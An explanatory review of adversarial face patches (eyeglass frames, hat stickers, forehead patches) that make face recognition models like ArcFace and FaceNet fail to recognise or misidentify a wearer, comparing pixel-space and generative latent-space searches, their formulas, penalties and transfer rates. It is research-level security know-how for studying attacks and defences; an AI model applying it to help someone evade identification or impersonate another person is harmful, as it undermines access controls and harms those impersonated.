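# Pixel-space and latent-space adversarial face patches: realism, search cost and effectiveness against hardened face recognition

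## What is an adversarial face patch, and how can one be searched for?

An adversarial face patch is a small patterned region, such as a sticker, a mask or the frame of a pair of glasses, that makes a face recognition model misidentify the person wearing it. The patch leaves much of the face visible and works through its pattern, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model makes a mistake.

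Adversarial face patches grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly, often in every pixel, so that a neural network misclassifies them but a person notices no change. Such changes require access to the digital image, whereas someone standing in front of a camera controls only their own appearance. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) therefore confined the changes to printed eyeglass frames. Three of the researchers wore the frames and escaped recognition at least 80% of the time. Their success rate at impersonating a particular person ranged from 16% to 88%, depending on the wearer and the target.

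Researchers now search for such patterns either by adjusting the colours of the patch directly (pixel-space search) or by adjusting the input of a generative model that produces the patch (latent-space search).

### How a model compares two faces

A typical face recognition system has a camera, a pre-processing step that aligns and normalises the picture, and a model (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*). The model turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The list has 128 entries in *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) and 512 in *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018). Both systems scale every embedding to a fixed length, so it lies on a sphere and only its direction matters.

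Training determines where the points lie. FaceNet learns from triplets, each containing two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. Training penalises the network unless the first photograph of the person lies closer to the second than to the stranger's by a set margin. ArcFace is trained to place each face closer in angle to the centre of its own identity than to any other centre, also by a set margin.

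In verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, the system computes the distance between the two embeddings and accepts the match if the distance falls below a threshold. Identification, which names an unknown face, compares the face's embedding with those of a gallery of known people and returns the nearest. FaceNet uses squared distance, which runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. Schroff and colleagues illustrate it with difficult pairs that a threshold of 1.1 classifies correctly. Other systems use the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, with a threshold between −1 and 1, as *UniTSFace* (2023) describes. For embeddings of length one, the two measures are interchangeable because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so a squared-distance threshold of 1.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.45.

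The arithmetic is easier to follow with embeddings of two numbers instead of 512. Suppose Anna's enrolled photograph has the embedding (1, 0) and Boris's has (−0.28, 0.96). Anna returns, and her new photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its squared distance from her enrolled photograph is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.40, well under the threshold of 1.1, so the system accepts her as Anna. Its squared distance from Boris's is 1.30, so the system does not match her to Boris. Now suppose Anna wears one of three hypothetical patches, each of which moves her embedding to a different place.

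| Anna's photograph | Embedding | Distance to Anna | Distance to Boris | The system accepts her as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 1.30 | Anna |
| Patch A | (0, −1) | 2.00 | 3.92 | neither |
| Patch B | (0.28, 0.96) | 1.44 | 0.31 | Boris |
| Patch C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 | both |

Patch A achieves dodging, which means the system no longer recognises Anna as herself. Patch B achieves dodging and also impersonation, in which the system takes the wearer for a chosen other person. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) counts every successful impersonation as a successful dodge. This is correct for the models attacked in that paper, which pick one name from a fixed list, but it need not be correct for verification, as patch C shows.

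Patches tested on real models can behave like patch C in the toy example. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, measured the average cosine similarity of patched faces to the wearer's own identity and to the target's. On one model the two were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.77. On FaceNet the patched faces remained closer to their wearers (0.69) than to their targets (0.48), although the patch had raised similarity to the target from 0.18.

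The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the patch achieves its aim. This rate depends on the threshold. If the toy threshold drops from 1.1 to 0.7, patch C matches nobody, and a successful impersonation becomes a dodge. Researchers therefore choose the threshold that gives a fixed false accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. *Adv-Diffusion* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) and *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), two studies of digitally edited faces, both set this rate at 0.01. The system then accepts one stranger in a hundred with no attack, which is lenient for anything that guards a door or a bank account. A stricter threshold would lower the impersonation rate by an amount that depends on how far past the original threshold the attacked faces had moved.

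### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the target model's architecture and parameters and can calculate exactly how a change in the image would move the embedding. A black-box attacker has neither and can proceed in one of two ways.

One black-box way to search for a patch is to send images to the target and learn from its responses. Each image sent is a query. A phone that stays locked reveals one bit per query, a service that returns a similarity score reveals more, and *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the target returns the whole embedding. The term "black-box" therefore covers attackers of very different strength.

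The other is to optimise the patch on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the target, and hope that it also works on the target. Success on a model not used in the optimisation is called transfer. Liu and colleagues test for it by optimising on three of four recognition models and measuring success on the fourth, rotating which model is left out. Transfer is possible because different models trained on similar faces for a similar purpose share some weaknesses, but it is unreliable because the search can also exploit quirks specific to the surrogate.

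### The formula for wearing a patch

Every patch attack combines a face and a pattern in the same way:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here x is the photograph, p is the patch image and x′ is the photograph with the patch in place. The binary mask M is a grid the same size as the photograph, with 1 wherever the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula therefore uses the patch's pixels where M is 1 and keeps the original photograph everywhere else.

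The older kind of adversarial example follows a different rule, x′ = x + δ, where δ covers the whole image and must be small enough to escape notice. A patch can change only a limited area, but the patch formula doesn't limit how far the colours in that area depart from skin or from anything a person would normally wear. Something other than the mask therefore has to make the patch look natural.

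Claudel and colleagues also randomly change the position, perspective or sharpness of p before placing it, so that the pattern does not depend on one exact view. Such transformations are common, and both kinds of search can include them.

### Pixel values or a code

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, write down the two searches in a form that makes them easy to compare. Let D(x′, t) be the squared distance, on the surrogate, between the patched face and a reference photograph t. For dodging, t is another photograph of the wearer and the attacker wants D as large as possible. For impersonation, t is a photograph of the target and the attacker wants D as small as possible. The two searches share this objective and the mask. They differ in what they are free to change:

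- Pixel-space search looks for the best p, treating every colour value inside the mask as an unknown.
- Latent-space search looks for the best s, where s is a code, h is a generative model that turns codes into images, and the patch has to be p = h(s).

Both searches run as a loop. The computer pastes the current patch onto the face, computes the embedding, measures the distance, works out how a small change in each unknown would alter that distance, shifts all the unknowns in the helpful direction, and repeats. In the latent version, the computer also traces these effects back through the generator to the code.

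Pixel-space and latent-space search usually differ in the number of unknowns. A face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, the size ArcFace takes, contains 37,632 colour values, so a patch covering a tenth of it gives pixel-space search about 3,800 numbers to set. A code for StyleGAN, a widely used generator of photorealistic faces, has 512 in its basic form. The more important difference is which patches each search can reach. If a patch had two grey pixels and the generator could only draw pairs of equal brightness, pixel-space search could settle on (0.1, 0.9), while latent-space search could only reach pairs such as (0.1, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5).

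Latent-space search therefore covers only some of the patches that pixel-space search could in principle find, so its best patch cannot beat the best pixel-space patch on the surrogate itself. Any advantage of latent-space search must lie in how the patch looks, how well it transfers, or how easily an imperfect search finds a good patch.

The restriction is tighter for some generative models than for others. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator learns to turn random codes into images that look real, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Once StyleGAN has been trained on portraits, an ordinary code produces a plausible face, and a small change to the code produces a slightly different face. A patch cut from such an image is likely to contain eyes, brows or skin.

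Latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, use an encoder to compress an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder to restore it. Another network learns to make new grids by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. The latent code keeps nearly everything visible in the image, and Liu and colleagues describe this latent space as perceptually equivalent to pixel space. Searching over it therefore restricts the patch much less than searching over a GAN's code. Because the decoder can also draw strange pictures, a search that changes the grid too much may produce an unnatural image. Claudel and colleagues, who search for a change to such a grid, penalize the size of that change for this reason. Generators may differ widely in how closely the images they can draw match what a passer-by would find normal.

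### Three methods under one label

The literature uses "latent space" for methods that search for different things.

Some methods optimise a separate code for each patch, as in the formulation above, using a generator that is trained before the attack begins and stays fixed throughout. Examples are GenAP, by Xiao and colleagues, and SAP-DIFF, which works on a diffusion model's latent. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), a paper on defending recognition systems, sorts the attacks in its tests into pixel-space and latent-space methods. It lists two attacks that refine a patch's colour values under pixel space, and lists GenAP and Face3DAdv, which accounts for the face's three-dimensional shape, under the latent space of a GAN.

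Others train a network whose output is the patch. Sharif and colleagues' adversarial generative nets are an early example. A generator learns to draw eyeglass frames while a discriminator compares them with real designs collected online. A second term in the objective rewards frames that fool the recognition model, and a weight balances the two aims. The attacker optimises the generator's weights rather than the random code it takes as input, so once training ends, fresh codes give new frames with very little computation. The approach suits patches meant to work for many wearers, and in white-box tests about five such frames were enough for about 90% of people to dodge recognition. Claudel and colleagues' more recent generator takes a photograph of the wearer and one of the target and produces a patch in a single pass. In its basic form, it outputs colour values without a generative prior.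 Their natural-looking variant combines a trained network with a diffusion model. The network proposes a change to the diffusion model's latent, and the diffusion model's frozen decoder draws the patch.

The two designs keep a patch realistic in different ways. An attack with a fixed generator searches only among the images that generator can already produce. An attack that trains the generator changes it to fool the recognition model, so the patches stay realistic only as far as the discriminator enforces it. The first design needs a new search for every patch, while the second does most of its computation up front, during training. Because of these differences, a result about one design is weak evidence about the other.

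The last group of methods edits the whole face instead of making a patch. Adv-Diffusion separates the regions people use to identify someone, such as eyes and nose, from the surrounding hair, accessories and background. A diffusion model then repaints the image so that most of the adversarial change falls in these surroundings. A mask guides the repainting, but the decoder redraws the entire picture. DiffAttack (July 2026) explicitly avoids masks and lets the change spread over the full image. Ahmadieh and Karimian call this latent-space optimisation, although for each pair of faces they adjust small weight matrices added to the diffusion network. Flux-Guard (2026), which aims to protect people's photographs from unwanted recognition, optimises a latent late in the generation process and limits the visible change with a perceptual penalty.

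These methods suit uploaded pictures but not attacks in front of a camera, because they repaint the photograph itself, which a person can't wear. They also avoid the hardest part of making a patch look natural, which is the border between the pattern and the skin. Ahmadieh and Karimian name the absence of "boundary halos" as a benefit of working without a mask. DiffAttack's average success rate of 84.86% across several recognition models is therefore not evidence that latent-space patches work, even though both use a latent space.

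### The claim in the survey

Wang and colleagues' survey labels 40 physical attacks on face recognition, published from 2016 to 2024, as either pixel or latent. Eleven are labelled latent, including GenAP, the adversarial generative nets and several methods that apply make-up. The pixel attacks are just as varied, and include two that search only for where to place an ordinary sticker and one that alters the geometry and texture of a three-dimensional face mesh.

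The survey claims that attacks which perturb every pixel of a patch have trouble producing realistic results and suffer from "potential ineffectiveness against complex or resistant systems". It says GAN-based methods address both problems and produce patches that are effective and hard to notice. The passage cites no experiment for the comparison.

The claim combines several propositions, and some could be true while others are false. Pixel-space patches might work even if they look odd, and generated patches might look better but work less well, because requiring realism restricts the search. "Resistant" could mean that the attacker has never had access to the model, that its makers hardened it by training or equipping it to withstand adversarial inputs, or that it is a commercial service with its own safeguards. Success against an unfamiliar model is weak evidence of success against a hardened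 one.

The three methods that the survey describes directly after the claim all train a generator, and its table marks them all as white-box attacks, so they provide evidence more about appearance than about performance against unfamiliar systems. The survey's overall ratings do not settle the matter either, because they grade attacks by what the attacker wears or shines on the face (accessories, stickers, make-up, infrared light, projected light) and combine pixel-space and latent-space methods within each grade. A fair test would hold the region, the surrogate, the objective and the target model constant and change only whether the search adjusts p or s.

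## Why do patches optimised pixel by pixel look unnatural and transfer poorly?

The first adversarial eyeglass frames needed strong colours because subtle patterns do not survive a printer. Sharif and colleagues first tried altering every pixel of a face photograph. Every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, and the average pixel on the face changed by only 1.7 of 255 brightness levels, probably too little for anyone to see. But when they printed and scanned a pattern, the average error per pixel was 22.9 levels, which would swamp such a small change. The frames cover only about 6.5% of the picture, but the search could make large colour changes there.

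On digital photographs, the frames dodged recognition in every attempt on three models and impersonated the chosen targets in every attempt on two of them. On the third, which recognises 2,622 celebrities, impersonation succeeded 91.67% of the time. Of the six impersonations with worn frames, two fooled the model in every photograph, two in about 88% of photographs and two in about 16%.

A later test by the same team was less favourable to pixel-space frames. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), three team members wore frames in front of four networks. Pixel-space frames achieved dodging in 67% of the video images and impersonation in 31%, compared with 97% and 70% for frames from the team's trained generator. One wearer accounts for nearly all of the dodging gap. His pixel-space frames never worked against three of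 the four networks, while the other two wearers averaged about 95%, close to the generator's 99% for the same two people. Without him, a gap of about 20 points remains in impersonation. However, the choice of targets favoured the generator, because the team picked a new target at random whenever the generator's frames failed.

*AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) attacked ArcFace with a rectangular sticker on the front of a hat, optimised separately for each of ten people with full access to the model. For nine of the ten, the cosine similarity between a photograph of them wearing the sticker and their reference photograph ended below 0.2. The similarity usually dropped by more than 0.5, and the two smaller drops were for children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because the threshold for ArcFace ranges from 0.328 to 0.823, depending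 on how many false matches an operator tolerates. Nine of the ten stickers would count as successful dodges at any threshold in that range.

Impersonating somebody is harder, and here the gap between the computer's estimate and the worn result becomes visible. Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, optimised greyscale patches against ArcFace, with two of the team as wearers. Without a patch, the wearers' photographs had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.70 to their own identity and below 0.30 to the target's. With a patch, the averages were:

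| Patch | Photographs | Similarity to wearer | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | used in the optimisation | 0.041 | 0.648 |
| Eyeglasses | new, patch added digitally | 0.317 | 0.451 |
| Eyeglasses | new, patch printed and worn | 0.305 | 0.363 |
| Forehead | used in the optimisation | −0.053 | 0.221 |
| Forehead | new, patch added digitally | 0.273 | 0.421 |
| Forehead | new, patch printed and worn | 0.323 | 0.391 |

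For the eyeglasses, similarity to the target fell by 0.285 in total, and 0.197 of that drop came from switching to new photographs, before the pattern was printed. The search had fitted the pattern to its particular photographs, even though it used 14 of them. With the forehead patch, similarity to the target rose on new photographs, and only the suppression of the wearer's own identity weakened. Each test used three to five photographs, so the results, especially for the forehead patch, may be due in large part to chance.

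In both worn tests the target led the wearer by only about 0.06, and a threshold of 0.4 would rule out both matches.

### What the smoothness and printability penalties repair

The basic objective measures only the distance between embeddings. A speckled frame and a plain one get the same score if they produce the same distance, and there are far more speckled frames than plain ones. The optimiser can also change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions whenever that improves the objective.

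The usual remedy is a smoothness penalty called total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Here pᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. The search balances this sum against the attack's gain. Take a single row of four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and suppose that brightening them changes the attack's gain by +3, −1, +2 and −3 per unit. Without a penalty, the best choice is to make the helpful pixels white and the harmful ones black. With a penalty of weight 1, the choice changes:

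| Row of pixels | Gain for the attack | Total variation | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The smoother second row comes out best despite giving up one unit of gain. If the weight rose above 3, the flat row would come out best and the attack would lose most of its effect. The calculation does not make any of the rows look like part of a pair of glasses.

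Researchers disagree about the main purpose of the penalty. Sharif and colleagues (2016) justified it on the grounds that colours in natural images change gradually and that cameras capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels badly. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) classes it as a robustness technique, while the 2024 survey of attacks on face recognition by Wang and colleagues lists it under imperceptibility. The argument about cameras follows from how they sample a scene, but the argument about appearance depends on what people notice, which the 2016 paper did not test. Sharif and colleagues wrote that only studies with human subjects could measure inconspicuousness adequately.

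The printability penalty has a narrower job. It compares a pixel's colour p̂ with every colour c on a list that the printer can reproduce, and multiplies the distances together:

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − c|

The product is zero when the colour is on the list and grows with the colour's distance from the listed colours. The penalty treats each pixel separately, so a harsh checkerboard of printable colours scores zero.

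The evidence on whether this penalty matters is mixed. Komkov and Petiushko dropped it because it made no difference in their experiments. Pautov and colleagues worked in greyscale because printed and photographed colours differed so much from the intended ones. But *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* reports a statistical analysis of worn frames in which a one-unit rise in the non-printability score cut the odds of success to about a third. Those frames came from the trained generator, which sometimes produced colours too extreme to print. Komkov and Petiushko's hat stickers were already optimised with a smoothness penalty, which may have kept their colours moderate enough.

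Smooth, printable patches can still look odd, because the penalties that remove speckle can leave a rough drawing of facial features where no one has them. Komkov and Petiushko's stickers, placed on a hat, resembled raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko suggest that the pattern imitates the feature that matters most when people recognise a face, but higher up, where the sticker sits. Pautov and colleagues also found sketches of facial parts in their patches.

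Each further flaw in appearance needs its own penalty. Wang and colleagues describe a mask attack with an optional penalty on black, meant to make the mask look less unusual. Their table covers 19 pixel-space attacks that use an accessory, a sticker or make-up. For making the attack look natural, it lists the smoothness penalty for nine, nothing for eight, and the use of ordinary stickers for the other two.

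Another option is to limit how far each colour may move from its starting value. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried this in 2018 on digital photographs, starting from frames of one solid colour. Without a limit, their pixel-space method succeeded at dodging in every attempt and at impersonation in 88% to 100% of attempts, depending on the network. A limit of just under half the brightness range left dodging at 100% but lowered impersonation on three of the four networks, to 78% at worst. A limit of about an eighth of the range reduced dodging to between 37% and 85% and impersonation to 13% or less. They concluded that limiting the colours harmed the attack without making the frames less conspicuous. Because they considered inconspicuousness "hard to specify precisely", they used a trained generator instead of writing another penalty.

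### Overfitting to the surrogate

Pautov and colleagues' eyeglass pattern overfitted to its training photographs. A pattern can also overfit to the surrogate model, and then it fails on other models even when the photograph stays the same. Komkov and Petiushko saw a mild form of this. Their stickers lowered similarity on other public recognition models, but by less than on the ArcFace model used to make them.

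In the four-pixel example, suppose a second model responds to the same pixels with +3, +1, −1 and −2. The speckled row 1, 0, 1, 0, which was best on the first model, has a gain of only 2 on the second, while the smoother row 1, 1, 1, 0 has a gain of 3. The search got its last unit of gain on the first model from a response that the second does not share. Real models have many such responses, because training pushes separate models to respond similarly to photographs of faces but not to arbitrary patterns on a pair of frames.

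Xiao and colleagues tested transfer using eyeglass-shaped patches and three open models, ArcFace, FaceNet and CosFace (a close relative of ArcFace). They optimised each patch on one model, the surrogate, and tested it on the other two, using 400 pairs of faces per test. Their stronger pixel-space method, which applies random transformations to the picture during the search, achieved impersonation in 97.75% to 100% of pairs on the surrogate itself. A version without the transformations reached 83% with FaceNet as the surrogate.

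In one experiment, they changed only the image from which the search began. The standard version starts from the wearer's own photograph. The alternative starts from the target's, so that the frames at first contain the corresponding strip of the target's face. For comparison, they also pasted that strip onto the wearer and did no optimisation at all. These are the impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity portraits:

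| Surrogate | Tested on | Strip pasted, no search | Search from wearer's photo | Search from target's photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | CosFace | 37.00% | 36.75% | 49.75% |
| ArcFace | FaceNet | 30.00% | 27.25% | 34.25% |
| CosFace | ArcFace | 47.25% | 45.50% | 52.50% |
| CosFace | FaceNet | 30.00% | 37.25% | 41.75% |
| FaceNet | ArcFace | 47.25% | 18.00% | 30.00% |
| FaceNet | CosFace | 37.00% | 22.00% | 33.00% |

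The new starting image raised transfer in every row, including by 13 points from ArcFace to CosFace. Both versions fooled ArcFace in every pair, so success on the surrogate did not show which patch would transfer better. With a mask-shaped patch, the ArcFace-to-CosFace rate also rose, from 31.25% to 42.50%. In identification against a gallery of 400 people, the rate with eyeglasses rose from 12.00% to 25.75%.

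Xiao and colleagues conclude that the search gets stuck in poor solutions near its starting point. The experiment also fits a simpler explanation, that the second starting image already contains real features of the target for the search to build on. In transfer from ArcFace to CosFace, a full search starting from the wearer's photograph did no better than pasting on the target's eye region.

The FaceNet rows show overfitting most clearly. The search that starts from the target's photograph begins with the pasted strip, which fools ArcFace in 47.25% of pairs. Optimising the strip on FaceNet lowers that rate to 30.00%, so an attacker targeting ArcFace would have done better to use it unoptimised.

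In the other experiment, Xiao and colleagues gradually raised the limit on how far each colour value could move from the starting image. They optimised the patches on ArcFace, using 200 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of everyday photographs. Success on CosFace and FaceNet rose, peaked at a limit of around 40 of 255 levels, and then fell. A larger limit still permits every patch that a smaller one allows, so the best available patch cannot have got worse. Beyond the peak, the search produced worse ones because it was guided only by the response of the surrogate, ArcFace.

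In dodging tests, transfer also depended heavily on the target model. Patches optimised on CosFace achieved dodging on FaceNet in 49.25% of the CelebA-HQ pairs, but on ArcFace in only 0.25%, or one pair in 400. The random transformations did not reliably improve transfer. Without them, the rates were higher, at 69.50% on FaceNet and 4.75% on ArcFace. In tests on five face recognition systems using *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for testing robustness, knowing the target's architecture helped a black-box attacker considerably more than knowing its training data.

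Pixel-space patches also transfer poorly between ordinary image classifiers. Xiao and colleagues tested a patch that covered about 7% of the picture and was optimised to produce one chosen wrong label. It succeeded on 89.9% of images against the surrogate model but on at most 0.4% against three other classifiers.

These results show that a pixel-space patch can be almost perfect on its surrogate and weak elsewhere, and that more freedom can make it weaker. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is today, because the experiments date from 2021 and the three face models from 2015 to 2018. The paper also used the pixel-space method as a baseline for its own latent-space method, so the baseline may not have been tuned well. The limit of 40 levels, however, favoured the baseline, because it was chosen by looking at success on the target models, which an attacker without access to those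 models could not do.

### A newer result without a generative model

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) suggests that unrestricted search causes these problems and that constraining the search can reduce them without a generator. The method builds a forehead patch for dodging by adding soft-edged blobs one at a time and keeping those that most reduce ArcFace's similarity score. The patch must be greyscale and left-right symmetric, and everyone uses the same patch.

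On pairs from LFW, this patch achieved dodging in 80.7% of cases on ArcFace and 86.4% on FaceNet, which was not used in the search. This transfer is stronger than in the pixel-space results from 2021, but unoptimised controls also achieved dodging on FaceNet. A forehead cut from a photograph of somebody else achieved 68.2% on FaceNet and 5.7% on ArcFace, and a plain grey rectangle achieved 15.9% and 2.3%. FaceNet is easily disrupted by anything on the forehead, so only about 18 points of the 86.4% come from the optimised pattern.

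Removing the restrictions one at a time lowered success on both models:

| Version of the patch | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale and mirrored | 80.7% | 86.4% |
| Colour allowed | 70.1% | 58.2% |
| Mirroring removed | 65.4% | 68.5% |

Overfitting to ArcFace, the surrogate model, cannot explain the drops on ArcFace itself. They may occur because the search has more possibilities to cover in a limited number of tries, or because the patches fit more closely to the two photographs of one person that guided the search. Colour looks most like a case of overfitting to the surrogate, because it caused a drop of 28 points on FaceNet and only 11 on ArcFace.

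The restrictions improved transfer, but the result is still a rectangular patch of grey blotches on the forehead, unlike anything a person would normally wear. Kaznacheev and colleagues argue that symmetry makes the pattern more natural, but they report no test with human observers. They also tested transfer only in the easier direction, optimising on ArcFace and testing on FaceNet and on SphereFace, an older relative of ArcFace that even the grey rectangle fooled 29.4% of the time. They did not test transfer from a weaker model to ArcFace, where the pixel-space dodging patches of 2021 had almost entirely failed.

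## What changes when the search moves into a generative model's latent space?

Kaznacheev and colleagues restricted their forehead patch with hand-written rules about colour and symmetry. GenAP, the 2021 method of Xiao and colleagues, instead restricts the patch with a generative network trained on photographs of faces. It keeps the objective of pixel-space search but adjusts the generator's latent code rather than the patch's colours.

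The search begins with a random code, from which the generator produces a synthetic face, and each adjustment to the code changes that face slightly. With a mask shaped like eyeglass frames, the patch is a strip of synthetic eyes, brows and skin that looks like part of another face.

### Capacity and regularity

Xiao and colleagues set two requirements for the images that the generator can produce. They need enough capacity, meaning that some of them must fool the surrogate, and enough regularity, meaning that these images should tend to fool other models as well.

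The four-pixel example shows why one can come without the other. The surrogate responds to brightening the pixels with +3, −1, +2 and −3, and the target with +3, +1, −1 and −2. Suppose that a total gain of 2 fools the surrogate and a gain of 3 fools the target. Four imaginary searches differ only in the rows they can draw:

| Rows the search can draw | Best row on the surrogate | Gain on the surrogate | Gain on the target |
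|---|---|---|---|
| Any row (pixel-space search) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Four equal pixels | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes (a, b, a, b) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Halves (a, a, b, b) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |

A generator of equal pixels has too little capacity and fools neither the surrogate nor the target. A generator of stripes can draw the best possible row for the surrogate, but that row fails on the target, just as it does in pixel-space search. Only the generator of halves fools both. Stripes and halves each leave the search two numbers to set, so having few unknowns is not enough to make a row transfer to the target. The generator must also produce rows to which the two models respond alike.

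Xiao and colleagues expected changes to a face, such as a thicker eyebrow or a different eye colour, to affect different recognition models in related ways.

### Transfer between three open models

Xiao and colleagues tested GenAP on the same three models as their pixel-space patches, using 400 pairs of photographs for dodging and another 400 for impersonation. These are the success rates for eyeglass-shaped patches on CelebA-HQ. The pixel-space columns show the variant that transferred best in each row, which favours the older approach.

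| Surrogate | Tested on | Dodging, pixel space | Dodging, GenAP | Impersonation, pixel space | Impersonation, GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | CosFace | 29.75% | 61.00% | 49.75% | 58.25% |
| ArcFace | FaceNet | 70.50% | 93.75% | 34.25% | 46.25% |
| CosFace | ArcFace | 4.75% | 53.75% | 52.50% | 65.75% |
| CosFace | FaceNet | 69.50% | 95.50% | 41.75% | 52.50% |
| FaceNet | ArcFace | 2.50% | 35.75% | 30.00% | 27.50% |
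| FaceNet | CosFace | 21.00% | 34.75% | 33.00% | 24.50% |

When patches were transferred from ArcFace to CosFace, GenAP raised the success rate from 29.75% to 61% for dodging and from 49.75% to 58.25% for impersonation. Dodging improved most in the other direction, from CosFace to ArcFace, where pixel-space patches almost never worked and GenAP's worked in more than half of the pairs.

With 400 pairs, chance can move a rate near 50% by about five points in either direction, so a single gain of 8.5 points is modest evidence. But impersonation improved by 8.5 to 13.25 points in all four rows where ArcFace or CosFace was the surrogate. On LFW, the ArcFace-to-CosFace rates rose from 25% to 48.5% for dodging and from 42.25% to 50% for impersonation. On CelebA-HQ, Xiao and colleagues measured rises from 11.75% to 38.75% and from 42.5% to 48.5% with a patch shaped like a respirator. GenAP also did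 better in most of their tests with printed frames and on two commercial services.

The clearest sign that the generator restricts the search comes from identification against a gallery of 400 people. With ArcFace as the surrogate, GenAP impersonated the target on ArcFace itself in 86.25% of cases, compared with 93.75% for the best pixel-space variant. On CosFace, GenAP succeeded in 34.25% of cases and pixel-space search in 25.75%. The generator of halves in the toy example likewise lowers success on the surrogate and raises it elsewhere.

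The dodging gains may overstate what the generator contributes. The main paper gives a limit of 40 brightness levels on colour changes in pixel-space search, but the supplement gives that limit only for impersonation. For dodging, it gives 255 levels, which is no limit. In the impersonation tests, a very loose limit made pixel-space patches transfer worse. If the supplement is right, the dodging baseline probably had the same weakness.

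The dodging tests also lacked a control in which a random stranger's eyes were pasted in, although for impersonation Xiao and colleagues did paste in the target's own features without any search. In Kaznacheev and colleagues' later tests, a stranger's forehead was usually enough to dodge FaceNet but seldom ArcFace. Much of GenAP's dodging success on FaceNet might therefore come from covering the eyes with someone else's, though this is less likely to explain its success on ArcFace.

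Randomly transforming the picture during the search, a common way to improve transfer, did not help GenAP. It lowered dodging success from 61% to 50.5% when patches were transferred from ArcFace to CosFace, and from 53.75% to 36.5% in the other direction. Xiao and colleagues describe the two versions as performing similarly, which fits their impersonation results better than their dodging results.

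### When FaceNet is the surrogate

Impersonation with FaceNet as the surrogate is the exception. GenAP succeeded 24.5% of the time against CosFace, compared with 33% for the best pixel-space variant and 37% for pasting in the corresponding strip of the target's photograph. Pasting also did far better than GenAP against ArcFace.

Part of the explanation is where each search starts. The best pixel-space variant starts from the target's own features, while GenAP starts from a random face. GenAP did somewhat better than the pixel-space variant without that advantage, which starts from the wearer's photograph. FaceNet's guidance was apparently too poor to lead the search from a random face to one that other models would match to the target.

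GenAP was also less able to fool FaceNet itself, succeeding in 90.25% of pairs, compared with 97.75% for pixel-space search. With the respirator mask, the rates were 70.75% and about 87%.

The exception depends on the photographs and the mask. On LFW, eyeglass patches from GenAP did better than pixel-space ones on ArcFace (24.5% against 16.5%) and about equally well on CosFace, though pasting did better than both. With the respirator mask, pixel-space search did better on both models and both sets of photographs.

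Dodging did not show this problem. With FaceNet as the surrogate, GenAP raised the dodging success rate on ArcFace from 2.5% to 35.75%. Errors in the surrogate's guidance do less harm in dodging because the patch only has to move the embedding away from the wearer, and resembling any of many different faces would do that, whereas an impersonation patch has to move it towards one particular person.

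### What the generator has to have learned

Xiao and colleagues then varied the generator while keeping ArcFace as the surrogate, impersonation as the aim and eyeglass frames as the region. They ran StyleGAN2, an improved version of StyleGAN, with three sets of weights. One set was random, one came from training on photographs of cars, and one from training on photographs of faces. On CelebA-HQ the patches succeeded at these rates:

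| Training of the generator | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Cars | 98.50% | 9.50% | 10.75% |
| Faces | 100.00% | 58.25% | 46.25% |

The untrained network lacked capacity, since its patches seldom fooled even the surrogate. The car-trained network had plenty of capacity but almost no regularity. Its patches fooled ArcFace nearly every time but transferred far less often than the pixel-space patches.

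Smoothness and realism alone do not explain how a generative model improves transfer, because a generator of cars also produces smooth, realistic pictures. The pixel-space baseline also had some facial content, because the limit on colour changes left much of the target's face in the patch, whereas car features are unrelated to face recognition.

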